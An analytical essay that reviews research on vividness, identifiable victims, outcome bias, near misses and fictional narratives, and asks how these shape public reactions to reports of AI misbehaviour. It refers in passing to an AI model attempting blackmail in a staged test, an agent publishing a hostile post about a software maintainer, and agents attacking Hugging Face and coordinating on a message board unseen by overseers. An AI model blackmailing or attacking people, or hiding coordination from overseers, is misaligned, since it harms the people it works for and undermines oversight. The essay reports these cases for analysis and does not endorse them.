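To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers give people the same argument in a vivid version and a plain one. In one experiment, the plain argument was that alcohol slows people's reactions and makes accidents more likely, while a vivid version included a warning about "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Comparing the blackmail story with a dull report about some other AI risk would not be a fair test of vividness, because the two would also differ in content.

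In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness and found little support for the belief that vivid messages are more persuasive. They concluded that the effect, as researchers had studied it, "is weak if existent at all".

One objection is that the vivid messages in these experiments were not vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, agree that many of the experiments in the review used questionable methods, such as comparing a recording with a printed text. But they point out that while a weak contrast could explain why vividness made no difference, it could not explain why some vivid messages did worse than plain ones.

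In 1988 Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson found a possible reason why people still believe that vivid information is more persuasive. According to Blondé and Girandola, participants in two experiments rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. An AI researcher who is sure that the blackmail story alarmed the public could be making the same mistake, by treating the impression that the story is persuasive as evidence that it persuaded people.

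### What 43 experiments found

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments, most of them with American students, from 27 papers. The paper's total of 7,575 participants counts people twice if they answered questions about both attitudes and intentions. The sample sizes listed for the separate experiments add up to about 5,200.

The analysis measured the effect of vividness as

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

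where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of people who got the vivid and plain versions, and *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores. The average effect was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for what people said they intended to do. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid version agreed with the message more than about 62% of those who got the plain one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

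These averages may be too high. Excluding the most extreme results cut them by almost half, to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Both effects remained statistically significant, and Blondé and Girandola describe their findings as unchanged. The pattern of results also suggested that small experiments with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. A formal test for this bias fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and Blondé and Girandola concluded that it was unlikely. It remains a real possibility, because both results were close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

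The experiments also disagreed with one another. In 8 of the 37 that measured attitudes, the vivid version did worse. Blondé and Girandola looked for conditions that might explain the differences:

- **Topic:** Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. A simple average of the results they list is about 0.66 for the 11 experiments on positive topics and 0.23 for the 15 on negative ones.
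- **Thoughts:** The effect on attitudes was larger in experiments where people had more positive thoughts about the message. Only six experiments provided this information.
- **Memory:** The effect was larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message, but this comparison used only eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions.
- **Personal stories:** Testimonials had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness did. Of the five experiments behind this result, three came from one advertising paper, and another reported the largest effect in the whole analysis.

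A warning about AI is a negative topic, so 0.23 is probably a better guide than 0.66. The blackmail story also resembles a personal story, which might give it an advantage, but five experiments with such uneven results are weak evidence for that.

The result for memory fits the idea that vivid messages work because they are easy to recall. However, it comes from comparing whole experiments, which could have differed in many other ways. Shedler and Manis tested the idea more directly in 1986. Vivid material affected both what people remembered and what they concluded, but a statistical model of the results indicated that their conclusions did not change because of what they remembered. A vivid story could therefore influence readers even if it is not the first example they recall later.

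In an earlier experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), vividness had no effect on people's judgments at first and made a difference only after a delay. *Beyond the obvious*, a paper on vividness in decision-making, cites both experiments as evidence that vivid information gets disproportionate weight, but they disagree on whether memory is the cause. If the delayed effect is real, a survey taken on the day the blackmail story broke would have missed part of the story's influence.

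### Details that distract

Taylor and Thompson suggested that laboratory experiments might hide the advantage of vivid messages. Participants usually have one message in front of them and know they should pay attention to it, whereas a newspaper reader can turn the page. In 1993 Frey and Eagly tested this by playing people vivid or plain recordings. They told some participants to listen carefully and let others attend to whatever they liked. They expected vividness to help in the second group, but the vivid message persuaded that group less than the plain one did. A second experiment gave the same result.

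Frey and Eagly's explanation was that vivid language fills people's minds with images that may have little to do with the argument. One of their messages argued that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer note that someone who pictures such a person threatening their flight would probably want to be told.

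Smith and Shaffer then tried to show that the right images could help. They gave 288 students a message on the same topic with either strong or weak arguments. One of the weak ones was that panicked passengers might soil the airport carpet. People who follow an argument closely should find the strong version much more convincing than the weak one, so the researchers used the difference between the two as a measure of how carefully people had read. On a nine-point scale, it was:

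- 2.59 points when the images supported the argument, such as a "zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls
- 2.08 points when the message was plain
- 1.19 points when the images were like those in Frey and Eagly's vivid message

The difference between the two vivid versions was statistically significant and came mainly from students who said they did not enjoy hard thinking. But across 31 experiments on attitudes, Blondé and Girandola found no sign that vividness worked better when it matched the argument, so this explanation remains uncertain.

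If it is right, the threat is a helpful detail in the blackmail story because it shows what the researchers were warning about, an AI agent acting against the people it works for. The affair could get in the way, since it only gives the model something to threaten with. A reader imagining the manager's marriage may not notice that the model could send emails without anyone's approval, which an office could change. Researchers could test this by replacing the affair with a dull accounting error, keeping the threat, and asking readers what had made the blackmail possible.

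A vivid message can fail for reasons other than distraction. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) argues, with support from a series of experiments, that the effect depends on whether the information the message brings to mind is favorable. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) uses this idea to explain why vividness so often has no effect. On this account, the same story could push two readers in opposite directions. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might think of times it helped, while someone who has only seen AI in films might think of *The Terminator*.

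### One untypical case

Reports of the blackmail test often include a caveat that the scenario was contrived. An experiment on attitudes to welfare suggests that such a caveat may influence readers less than its writers hope. Macmillan's *Characteristics of the Message*, part of a social psychology textbook, describes how Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) had people read a vivid article about a woman who had abused the welfare system for years. The researchers then told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, and others that she was untypical and had been on welfare much longer than most. A third group did not read about her.

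Both groups of readers had less favorable attitudes toward welfare recipients in general than the people who had not read the article. They gave lower ratings on questions such as how hard people on welfare work to improve their situations. Whether the researchers had called the woman typical or untypical made no difference.

One case can reasonably change a reader's opinion slightly. Suppose a reader has known 50 people on welfare and would rate their effort at 6 out of 10 on average. If she then reads about a woman she would rate at 1, the average for all 51 falls to about 5.9. Her opinion should change even less if she knows that the woman is unusual, because an unusual case is weak evidence about everyone else. But the people who were told that the woman was unusual reacted as strongly as those who were told that she was typical.

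The experiment is better evidence about caveats than about vividness. Its third group read nothing about the woman, rather than a plain account of the same facts, so a dull article might have lowered people's opinions just as much. The experiment found no difference between the two groups of readers, but it could have missed a small effect of the caveat.

Similarly, people may read that an AI test scenario was contrived, understand this, and still come away with a lower opinion of AI systems in general. But they would have more reason to do so than the welfare readers did. One welfare recipient's dishonesty reveals almost nothing about another recipient, whereas offices that use the same AI model are all using copies of one system. Its behavior in a test is therefore some evidence of what it could do elsewhere, even though the test situation was untypical.

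It is therefore fairly sensible for a reader to become warier of Claude Opus 4 after reading about the test. A reader who concludes that every AI system is likely to resort to blackmail is closer to the mistake in the welfare experiment, although the case for some wider concern is stronger here because several companies' models resorted to blackmail in the same test. The welfare experiment measured only attitudes, so readers may still take the caveat into account when they estimate how often AI blackmail happens, even if it doesn't change their general attitude.

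### How much vividness adds

Most choices about how to present a message make little difference to how well it persuades. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compared 30 such choices using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median effect across the 30 choices was a correlation (*r*) of about 0.10, where 0 means that the two versions of a message persuade equally well.

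| Choice | Average *r* | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence rather than less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Strong arguments rather than weak ones | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Vivid rather than plain | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| A story rather than another format | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Text with pictures rather than text alone | 0.056 | −0.240 to 0.342 |
| Statistics rather than a narrative as evidence | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 |

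Vividness had the tenth-largest effect of the 30. This does not confirm the earlier result, because O'Keefe and Hoeken took their figures for vividness from Blondé and Girandola's 37 attitude experiments. A correlation of 0.15 equals a *d* of about 0.30 and means that vividness accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's attitudes (0.15² = 0.0225).

The last column is more useful to someone writing a single article. It shows the range in which the result of one new study would probably fall, which for vividness includes effects well below zero. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the vivid version of a message would do worse than the plain one about one time in six. Only two of the 30 choices had a range entirely above zero, and one of those was giving more evidence. An article about the blackmail test would probably gain more from reporting the results for all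 16 models than from another paragraph about the affair.

The table also casts doubt on the idea that the blackmail story must be more persuasive than the 96% figure. When researchers compared statistics with narratives as evidence, statistics had a tiny advantage that could easily be due to chance.

All these effects compare one version of a message with another. A small difference does not mean that the message failed, since both versions can be very persuasive. People may change their minds a great deal after reading about the blackmail test, but probably mainly because of what the model did rather than how vividly someone described it.

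This research therefore gives the third premise little support. A staged test can be as vivid as a real event, or more so, because researchers choose its details. Even a dull test would probably be only slightly less persuasive than a vivid one. If having no victims makes a staged test less persuasive, the reason must be something other than dullness, such as readers knowing that no particular person suffered.

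## Identifiable victims

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help to one specific person than to unnamed or statistical people. It is the most obvious reason to expect a staged test, which has no real victim, to move people less than real harm does. But several large studies have failed to find the effect. Most of the experiments also measured donations, which reflect how much people want to help, not how likely they think the harm is.

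### A family already chosen

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a particular person's death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is only statistical. A standard example is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000, which might have saved many more children if spent on preventive health care.

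Her case differed from a statistic in several ways. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes of the effect. An identified victim is more vivid, is certain to be in trouble, and is already in trouble when people decide whether to help. She is also the whole of the group at risk, whereas a statistical victim is one among thousands or millions. Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments strongly supported only the last of these causes.

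Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, suspected that people sympathize with identified victims for reasons beyond the details they are given. Because any detail about a victim, even a first name, might attract sympathy for its own sake, the researchers gave no details and changed only whether someone had already picked the victim.

In a laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University played a game in which everyone began with $10 and half then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the number before choosing how much to give gave $3.42 on average, while those who chose the amount first gave $2.12. Nearly the same share of each group gave nothing, so the difference came from larger gifts.

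The second experiment took place in airports, shopping centers and other public places around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and asked for money to house one of them. People gave an average of $2.93 when told that the charity had already chosen the family, without being told which, and $2.33 when told that it would choose later. The difference was only just statistically significant.

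These experiments do not show why the timing mattered. Small and Loewenstein had 42 other students each read one of the two letters, and both groups reported about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added the details that Small and Loewenstein had left out. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight sick children who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The students said how much they would give, and the table shows the average pledge in shekels.

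| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

For a single child, only the version with a picture led students to promise significantly more than the version with no details did. For eight children, the details made no significant difference. Students also promised no more to save eight lives than to save one.

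A second study with 112 students produced a similar pattern. They promised an average of 52.9 shekels to a child with a name and picture and 36.1 to a child without them, and they reported more distress about the named child. But the promises varied widely. If the four groups were of equal size, the standard error of the 16.8-shekel difference was about 17 shekels, so chance could easily have produced it. The difference was significant when Kogut and Ritov analyzed the logarithms of the amounts, which reduces the influence of a few very large promises.

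In the third study, 78 students could give away real money, including the 10 shekels they had just earned. They gave 6.37 shekels to one child and 3.22 to a group of eight. All of these children were identified by name and picture, so the difference doesn't show whether identifying a child affected how much students gave.

### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments are by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other listed facts about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa.

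In the first study, which had 121 participants, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. Others first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 after reading about Rokia and $1.26 after reading the statistics, so the lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing donations to Rokia.

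A third study, with 159 people, tested a letter that combined Rokia's story with the statistics. Her story alone brought in an average of $2.38, the statistics alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43. Reports of the blackmail test usually combine them too, describing a threatened manager and giving a percentage. If the finding is sound and applies to more than donations, the percentage could reduce any sympathy readers feel for the manager.

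The other two studies found no overall difference between donations from people who read about Rokia and donations from people who read the statistics. In one study, everybody had read the lesson. In the other, people gave Rokia $2.34 after answering questions about their feelings and $1.19 after doing arithmetic. Feelings may therefore matter, although in the first study people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

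*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the two letters differed in more than whether the victim was identifiable. Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story about a child and explained how the money would help her. The other had no picture, listed facts, covered adults as well as children and did not explain what a donation would do. Any of these differences could have raised the donations.

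### Larger studies

Hart and colleagues removed these differences in an experiment with 1,085 Americans. Participants read about one person or many, and saw a photograph, a map or no image. An earlier experiment with 924 people compared appeals for one single mother, five, millions, and one together with the millions. Neither experiment found a significant difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many.

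FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research, under the entry *Sympathy and callousness*. That attempt, by Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), also found no support for the effect. The confidence interval implied that identifying the victim explained at most 0.3% of the variation in what people gave.

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online. The combination of one child and identifying details had explained about 6% of the variation in promised donations in the original study, but explained essentially none in the replication. A single child with a name and picture attracted no more money than a single child without them.

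In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, a third of the already small figure for vivid messages. Even that may be too high, because the largest studies in the set found almost no effect. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data, allowing for the likelihood that journals had favored positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002.

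That last number looks more precise than it is. The method behind it averages the estimates from two possibilities, that there is an effect and that there is none. If an analysis gives a 6% probability to an effect of 0.03 and a 94% probability to no effect, it reports an average of about 0.002, which matches neither possibility. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the method can shrink real effects in this way, and that an estimate near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. But this objection doesn't apply to the experiments by Hart and Majumder, which found no effect without using such averaging.

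More recent work mostly agrees with them. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes five experiments in which identified victims produced stronger feelings but not larger donations. Donations did rise with "unit asking", in which people first consider how much they would give to help one person and then decide how much to give for the whole group. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that researchers at VU Amsterdam reached similar conclusions in a review released in July 2026. Unit asking held up in later tests, while the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. The review has not yet been peer reviewed.

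An average near zero could also result from opposing effects that cancel out. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (2025) reports that thinking abstractly about a cause made people more helpful if they placed little value on loyalty, but less helpful if they valued it highly. If so, a story about one person might win over some readers and lose others. The effect might then hold for some people, but it would no longer be a general rule about how people respond to victims.

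### Objections to the replications

Majumder and colleagues' use of imaginary donations does not easily explain why they didn't find the effect. The study they were repeating also used imaginary donations and did find it, and the failed field experiments in the Amsterdam review are further evidence against this explanation. Defenders of the effect can still argue that people may feel less when no money is at stake, as Small and Loewenstein suggested when their follow-up survey found no difference in sympathy.

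A better objection is that the replication allowed only whole-dollar answers from $0 to $5, while Kogut and Ritov let students name any amount. The average answer in the replication was about $3, and many people chose the maximum. Someone who would have promised $50 to a named child and $20 to an unnamed one would have answered $5 in both cases.

The participants and materials also differed. The original participants were Israeli students reading about children with Israeli names, while the new ones were American online workers reading about children with American names. The researchers also slightly distorted the pictures to make the children harder to recognize. Any of these changes might have affected the result. But an effect that appears only among certain students looking at certain photographs would be of little use for predicting how the public will react to news about AI.

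The replication was sensitive enough to detect a different effect, in which participants were willing to give about a quarter of a standard deviation less to named Russian children than to named American ones. Whether readers see a victim as one of their own may therefore matter more than whether they know the victim's name.

### Helping a person and judging a risk

Even a large and reliable identifiable victim effect would not show that naming victims makes a harm seem more probable. A donor who gives Rokia $2.83 is not estimating the chance of famine in Mali, let alone her own chance of going hungry. A reader could send $50 to someone whom an AI agent had blackmailed and still think it would almost never happen again. Another reader could give nothing because he finds the victim unsympathetic, but think the risk is high enough to cancel his own agent.

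The two judgments also depend on different facts. Rescuing someone from a freak accident makes sense however rare such accidents are, because she needs help. But how rare an accident is matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use an AI agent.

Stapel and Velthuijsen (1996), as summarized by Kogut and Ritov, did measure perceived risk. People who read vivid, concrete newspaper reports of a car accident thought they were more likely to have one themselves than people who read a duller version of the same information. This supports the idea that a specific case can affect how people see their own risk. But the reports differed in how vivid they were, not simply in whether the victim had a name, and the study is 30 years old.

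Research on policy has sometimes found the reverse of the identifiable victim effect. Hart and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, in which Americans supported welfare policies more after seeing information about poverty in general than after a story about one poor person. In another study, news that climate change endangered many polar bears produced more support for climate policy than news about one bear. A possible reason is that a story about an individual can lead readers to ask what that individual did wrong.

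Hart and colleagues measured donations and policy support together in an experiment with 924 people. Participants rated three possible bills, which would fund emergency aid, fund job training, or cut a food program for single mothers. Focusing on one woman did not significantly change support for the bills. The safest prediction is therefore that adding a named victim to a story about AI will do little to change readers' views on regulation.

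### The people in AI stories

The manager in the blackmail test has a name, a job and a secret, which makes him more identifiable than the family in the Habitat for Humanity letter, since readers knew almost nothing about which family would get the house. But he is fictional, and the family was real, so in that sense he is less identifiable. The identifiable victim effect is defined by how much help people give, and nobody can help the manager, so it can't be used to predict reactions to him.

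The fictional senior employee, who has an affair and discusses it on his work email, would be unlikely to produce a strong identifiable victim effect even if he were real. Lee and Feeley found the effect most reliable for a photographed child living in poverty who bore little responsibility for needing help. Some readers may conclude that the story's lesson is to keep secrets out of work email.

The model may be easier to identify than the victim. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at statistical ones, and therefore punished them more. Reports of the blackmail test named Claude Opus 4 and quoted its threat, while the real attack on Hugging Face came from hundreds of agents. If people react to AI models as they do to human wrongdoers, the staged test could produce more anger than the real attack. No experiment cited here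 has tested this, and the finding about anger comes from the same period as the donation studies that later failed to replicate.

Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post, fits the definition much better. He is real, readers know his name, and they could help him, for example by defending him online. Other volunteers who maintain free software have another reason to care, because he is one of them. The results for Russian and American children suggest that this shared identity could matter more than his name.

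His case also suggests a useful experiment. Researchers could write an account of an agent publishing a hostile post about a software maintainer, and vary whether it names the maintainer and whether it says the attack was real or part of a simulation. They would then ask readers how likely such attacks are, what the government should do about them, and how much they would give to a fund for people in the maintainer's position. The experiment would need about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment had fewer than 40.

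### Named victims and cause

Naming a victim can make a harm seem better established than it is. Shambaugh's identity and the attack on him are certain, but it is unclear how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. If a person told the agent to write the post, the case is mostly evidence about that person. Learning more about Shambaugh would not help answer this question, but the agent's instructions and records might.

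The same problem is more serious in lawsuits over deaths. Parents in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, over the suicides of teenage sons who had confided in chatbots. News reports named the boys and showed their photographs. They were real people who died, so they are closer to the original idea of an identifiable victim than anything in the blackmail test. But a lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, and chatbot use may or may not have caused a death that followed it.

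Individual cases cannot show how much harm chatbots do. If 10 million people use a chatbot, and 1 in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year without it, then 1,000 users would die that year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, 1,050 would die. In either situation, reporters could name every person who died and find a grieving family, and the stories would look much the same.

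Records of the conversations can reveal more than a victim's name does. If they show that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself, that is evidence of a dangerous failure, whatever else was going on in his life, and may be enough for a court to hold the company responsible. But it doesn't establish what he would have done without the chatbot. Estimating the overall effect of chatbots would require comparing users with similar non-users. The users would have to include those whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help, who seldom appear in the news.

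## Events that hurt nobody: near misses, fiction and tests

An event can be alarming even if it has no victim. A near miss is a real event that could have caused harm but didn't, by luck or by design. In fiction, the danger and the people facing it are made up. A test such as the blackmail experiment falls between the two because it puts an AI model's real behavior in an invented setting.

| Event | Setting | Behavior or danger | Why nobody was hurt |
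|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city | Real | Real | Luck |
| Fiction, such as a film about nuclear war | Invented | Invented | It never happened |
| The blackmail test | Invented | Real | There was nobody to hurt |

Near misses tend to reassure people more than they should, while stories can change people's beliefs even when they know the events are invented. Reactions to a test may therefore depend on whether it seems more like a near miss or a story.

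### Judging a decision by its result

In 1988 Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. The students gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well than to ones that had turned out badly, even when the decision-maker had the same information in both cases. This tendency is called outcome bias.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated part of the experiment online with 692 people. They all read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant learned either that the operation had succeeded or that it had failed, then rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

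| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gaps equal 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of vividness on attitudes. In the original experiment, students rated the same decision twice, once with each outcome, and some remembered their earlier answers. In the new experiment, each person saw only one outcome, as a newspaper reader would.

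The result still rests on a single medical case, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists no other replication. No one rated the decision without knowing its outcome, so we can't tell from the ratings whether success raised them or failure lowered them.

"Bias" may also be too strong a word, since most participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 people said it should not, and even they gave higher ratings after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96).

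If people judge an AI model as they judge a physician, a threatening email should seem worse when it ruins a real executive's career than when it is sent to an invented executive. This supports the common claim about staged tests better than the research on vividness or identifiable victims does. But it predicts how harshly people will judge the model's conduct, not how likely they will think the model is to repeat it.

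Studies also differ on how harm affects blame. In a study by Tostain and Lebreuilly (2008), people held a driver more responsible for an accident with severe consequences than for one with mild consequences. Aiyer and colleagues, who cite that study, found that people held a physician or patient slightly more responsible for a success than for a failure.

An article about the blackmail test could weaken outcome bias by describing what the model was trying to do. Sezer and colleagues (2016) found that people relied less on outcomes when researchers drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions. Press accounts that quoted the model's threat may have had a similar effect.

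### Near misses that look like successes

Outcome bias helps explain why organizations often learn little from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped prevent failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one.

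In later experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They seemed to feel safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that near misses change how dangerous the consequences seem rather than how likely the event seems. A survey that measured only perceived probability could therefore miss the effect.

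Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied decisions about floods and hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Residents learn something about their flood wall when it holds back a record flood, but not when the storm turns away before reaching it.

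Suppose a company has an AI agent carry out 100 tasks. In one of them, the agent tries to send a confidential file to an outsider, but the email bounces because of a typing error in the address. The chance of harm per task is

*r* = *a* × *c*

where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts such a thing and *c* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the company knew nothing about either number beforehand, Laplace's rule can estimate both:

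| After 100 tasks | Estimate of *a* | Estimate of *c* | Chance of harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 1/102 | 1/2 | 0.49% |
| One attempt, which failed | 2/102 | 1/3 | 0.65% |

The failed attempt is slightly reassuring about *c*, but it doubles the estimate of *a*, so the company should be about a third more worried than if nothing had happened. A manager who counts the bounced email as a success would become less worried.

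### Resilience and vulnerability

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

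Dillon calls the first kind a resilient near miss, because the escape seems to show that the system can cope, and the second a vulnerable near miss. People can often interpret the same event either way. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is well protected or that only the tree saved it.

Information about damage can change how people respond to a near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who learned of an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of no near miss or of one with obvious bad consequences. Learning of the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but it did not change their general willingness to take risks.

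Most of these findings come from the same few researchers' studies of how people respond to written scenarios. Evidence from a real evacuation is less clear. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that year. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

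Organizations may be able to train themselves to notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize a near miss, rather than count it as a success, when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. A study of past records can't prove that this emphasis caused the difference, since other things at NASA also changed over those two decades.

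### "The model attempted blackmail and no one was harmed"

The manager in the blackmail test was fictional, so the test was not strictly a near miss, in which people escape harm by luck. But a reader could still see the story as a sign of either resilience or vulnerability.

On the resilient reading, the safety system worked, because Anthropic looked for a dangerous behavior, found it and told the public. On the vulnerable reading, the model took every step needed to carry out blackmail, and the same email in a real office would have harmed someone.

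When a model misbehaves in a staged test, the test is evidence of the developer's willingness to look for faults, and the misbehavior is evidence about the model. Readers go wrong when they also treat the lack of harm as evidence about the model. Nobody could have been harmed whatever the model did, so the lack of harm doesn't show how safe it is.

Small changes in wording might affect how cautious readers become. One article could end by saying that no one was harmed, and another by saying that harm was avoided only because the manager was fictional. The hurricane experiments suggest that readers of the second article would be more careful about giving an agent access to their email, though participants in those experiments were not judging AI systems.

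The attack on Hugging Face is closer to a real near miss, because the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A user might conclude that the company's defenses had worked, or that agents had come alarmingly close to files that many people download.

The people who restarted OpenAI's evaluations after the outage in July did not know about the agents' message board. That explains their decision at least as well as the idea that a near miss had falsely reassured them.

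### Stories labeled as fiction

If readers treat the blackmail test as a story, its effect on them may depend on how absorbed they become. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation". A transported reader pays close attention, pictures the events, reacts emotionally and loses touch with some facts about the real world.

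They measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether readers could easily picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and thought better of its sympathetic characters. In a second experiment, more absorbed readers also found fewer false notes in the story.

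These links could partly reflect differences between people who get absorbed in stories and people who don't. In the last of the four experiments, Green and Brock therefore used instructions to try to change how absorbed people became. Less absorbed readers again changed their beliefs less.

Calling the story fact or fiction generally made no detectable difference to people's absorption or beliefs. The two larger experiments had 274 and 258 participants. Even if the first had split its readers equally between two labels, it would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so a "fiction" label could have had a modest effect that went unnoticed.

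One possible reason is that people accept what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader may be unwilling or unable to make that effort. Green and Brock cite work by Gerrig and Prentice (1991) in which readers appeared to accept false claims from fiction, such as that mental illness is contagious. They also suggest that transportation makes a story seem more like real experience, which fits Hertwig and Wulff's view that description and experience lie on a continuum.

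A "fact" label can make readers more critical. *Fact versus fiction labeling* (Green, Garst and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments in which 392 students were given a speech labeled as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students appeared to scrutinize the speech more closely when they thought it was real, but it was equally persuasive under both labels.

These results suggest that adding "in a simulation" to a report of the blackmail test may do little to reduce its effect on readers. The phrase is a weaker disclaimer than "fiction", because the model really wrote the email. But a short news item about a manager's mailbox is unlikely to absorb readers as deeply as a full account of a child's murder, so they may find it easier to stop and question it.

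### Two disaster films

Films offer a test on a much larger scale. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Adams and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans around the time of the broadcast and found little change in their views, although Tversky and Kahneman expected a film about nuclear war to make such a war seem more likely by helping people imagine it. Many viewers probably already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, so they may have learned little from the film.

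Leiserowitz (2004) found that Americans who had seen the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) were more concerned about climate change than those who had not. But people who were already concerned may have been more likely to see it. Only about one adult in ten had seen the film, so even a large effect on viewers would hardly have changed national opinion.

Lowe and colleagues (2006) studied British cinemagoers who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which a new ice age arrives within days. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change and many wanted to do something about it, but they thought it was less likely to cause extreme events. The film's disaster was so implausible that it may have made real forecasts seem exaggerated too.

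A single average of the film's effect on viewers would have hidden this split between concern and perceived probability. A dramatic account of the blackmail test could likewise make readers uneasy about AI while convincing them that such behavior happens only in far-fetched plots.

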